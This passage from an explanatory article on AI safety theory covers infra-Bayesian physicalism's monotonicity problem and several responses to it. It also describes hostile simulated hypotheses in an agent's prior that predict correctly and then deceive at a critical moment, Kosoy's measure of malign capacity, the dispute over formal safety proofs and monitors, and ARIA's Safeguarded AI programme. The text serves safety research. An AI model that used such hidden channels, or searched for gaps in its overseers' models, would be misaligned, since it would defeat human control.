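1. Any description of the universe might be a rough summary of a more detailed one. A description in terms of quantum fields, for instance, might omit some finer structure.
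2. Programs that the rough description does not mention might be running in that finer structure.
3. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it is not.
4. Under the worst-case rule, the agent treats any program it dislikes as running already, so it gains nothing by preventing it.

Suppose a program that simulates a suffering person is worth −10 if it runs, and one that simulates a happy person is worth 3. Neither is running now.

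| Choice | True value | Worst-case value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run neither | 0 | −10 |
| Run both | −7 | −7 |
| Run only the happy one | 3 | −7 |

The agent counts the suffering in every row but counts the happiness only when it knows the happy program is running. It therefore prefers running both programs to running neither, and it would not give up anything to avoid the suffering.

Matolcsi argued in April 2023 that the problem can arise without physicalism if an agent cannot rule out hidden copies of a bad event and each additional copy adds less harm than the one before. Suppose *n* identical cases of torture have a badness of 1000√*n*. The first adds 1,000, but if the worst case already includes a trillion hidden copies, another adds only about 0.0005. The agent would therefore torture someone in return for a child getting an ice cream, worth 1. It assumes there are no hidden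 ice creams, because those would be good. If badness grew in proportion to the number of copies, another case of torture would always add 1,000, and the agent would refuse.

Kosoy replied that the problem arises only if the agent's uncertainty is so broad that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes such broad uncertainty because it makes hypotheses behave well mathematically when the agent moves to a more detailed description. She conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. An infra-Bayesian agent with narrower credal sets need not have the problem.

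She has also suggested that the consequences might be tolerable, because an agent that uses resources to create suffering gives up the happiness it could have created with them. In the example, running two different happy programs would be worth −4 to the agent, so it would choose them over one happy and one suffering program. Matolcsi strongly rejects this defence. It fails whenever the agent can get something else by creating suffering with few resources, as in the offer of an ice cream.

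Marcus Ogren proposed a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). The original bridge transform keeps every belief about running programs that is consistent with the hypothesis, including the belief that all of them are running. Ogren's conservative version starts from the beliefs under which the physical history settles as few computations as possible. In the example, an agent could then conclude that the suffering program was not running and would run only the happy one.

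Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a coherent belief about which programs run, and that applying it again to such a belief changes nothing. Physicalism therefore does not require the monotonicity principle. But the repaired agent relies more heavily on its description of the universe being detailed enough, an assumption the original transform avoided.

### Hostile hypotheses in the prior

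An agent may also face an adversary inside its own prior. A prior over a large class of programs includes some that simulate whole worlds, and beings in such a world might try to influence anyone who relies on the program's predictions. Like the disaster-predicting copy in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, such a program could make the same predictions as the true hypothesis for years, so no evidence would count against it, and then make a false prediction at a critical moment.

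Physicalism may help with some of these hypotheses. To an agent with a Cartesian boundary, "someone is simulating my camera" can look simple because the hypothesis only has to account for the camera. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a physicalist agent gives such hypotheses little weight. This reduces the adversary's share of the prior but does not establish what the adversary can do with the remaining share.

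Kosoy has proposed a way to measure that, in work with Johannes Treutlein. It begins with Knightian entropy, which measures how much freedom a credal set leaves. Suppose a sender can communicate only by choosing a distribution from the set, and the receiver sees an outcome drawn at random from that distribution. The Knightian entropy is the most information the receiver can learn about the message on average.

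For a single yes-or-no outcome, the values are as follows.

| Probability of yes | Knightian entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 |

If only one distribution is allowed, the sender has no choice to make and can't send a message, however random the outcome is. A sender who can choose any probability can transmit a full bit. If the probability must stay between 0.3 and 0.7, the sender can only make one outcome more likely than the other, so most of the message is lost to noise.

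To apply this to a learning algorithm, suppose that a fraction ε of its prior belongs to hostile hypotheses. Each way of filling that fraction leads to a distribution over the agent's actions and observations in *n* steps, and these distributions generate a credal set. The algorithm's malign capacity is the highest Knightian entropy this set can have across all the environments and honest parts of the prior under consideration. It limits how much information can pass from hostile hypotheses into the world through the agent.

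Kosoy aims to find low-regret algorithms whose malign capacity grows no faster than a power of log *n*. At a steady 0.12 bits per step, hostile hypotheses could transmit about 120,000 bits in a million steps, enough for a substantial program. If the capacity were the square of log<sub>2</sub> *n*, they could transmit about 400 bits.

This is a target for future algorithms. A small capacity would not by itself make an agent safe, because one bit is enough to decide whether to open a valve. The measure is better suited to ruling out attacks that need detailed instructions, and the designer still has to prevent any short message from doing serious damage.

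### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader, three-part programme for proving safety. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The approach can use imprecise probability in the world model, in which case the verifier has to prove that harm stays within a limit for every distribution in a set. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for examples of situations where ordinary probabilities are not enough. Suppose a controller for an electricity grid causes a blackout with probability 0.02 during a surge in demand and never otherwise. If the chance of a surge on a given day is between 0.01 and 0.05, the chance of a blackout is between 0.0002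 and 0.001, so the controller meets a limit of 0.001 a day. If the evidence supports only an upper bound of 0.1 for surges, the chance of a blackout could be as high as 0.002, and the proof fails.

Critics of formal verification object that a proof concerns symbols rather than the physical world, where harm happens, so it cannot establish that the model of the grid is accurate. The calculation above would remain correct even if an attacker falsified the sensor readings or deceived an engineer. Many of the harms that people fear most from advanced AI involve human behaviour or biology, which are far harder to model than an electrical circuit. Even with an accurate model, somebody would have to define a word like "harm" precisely.

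Supporters can answer that engineers already design bridges and aircraft with imperfect models. The engineers allow a safety margin, test the model and revise it after failures. A formal proof makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge each one. A monitor can also compare observations with the model and switch to a simpler, trusted controller when they don't match.

These replies are strongest for physical systems, such as bridges, that do not respond to the proof. A capable counterpart may search for whatever the designers left out of the model. Monitoring also comes too late if the first observation outside the model is the harm itself. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the danger in a particular application comes from things that people can model, and whether they can physically block the rest.

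### Safeguarded AI since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work of this kind through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. In the original design, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, researchers would build a language for formal world models and specifications, and a platform to check proof certificates. Other teams would develop AI systems able to use these tools and apply the results in areas such as energy and supply chains.

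The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning research because he had come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the agency now considers that assumption false.

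*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the revised plan. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. The main goal is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is supporting eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

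The change of direction avoids part of the critics' objection. Program code is already a formal object, so a proof can apply to the code that will run instead of a simplified model of it. The proof still assumes that the hardware executes the code correctly and that the specification covers every important way to attack it. For example, an encryption routine proved correct can still reveal its key through its running time if the specification does not mention timing. ARIA described the 2026 funding call as having two tracks, one for building and verifying components and one for adversarial evaluation.
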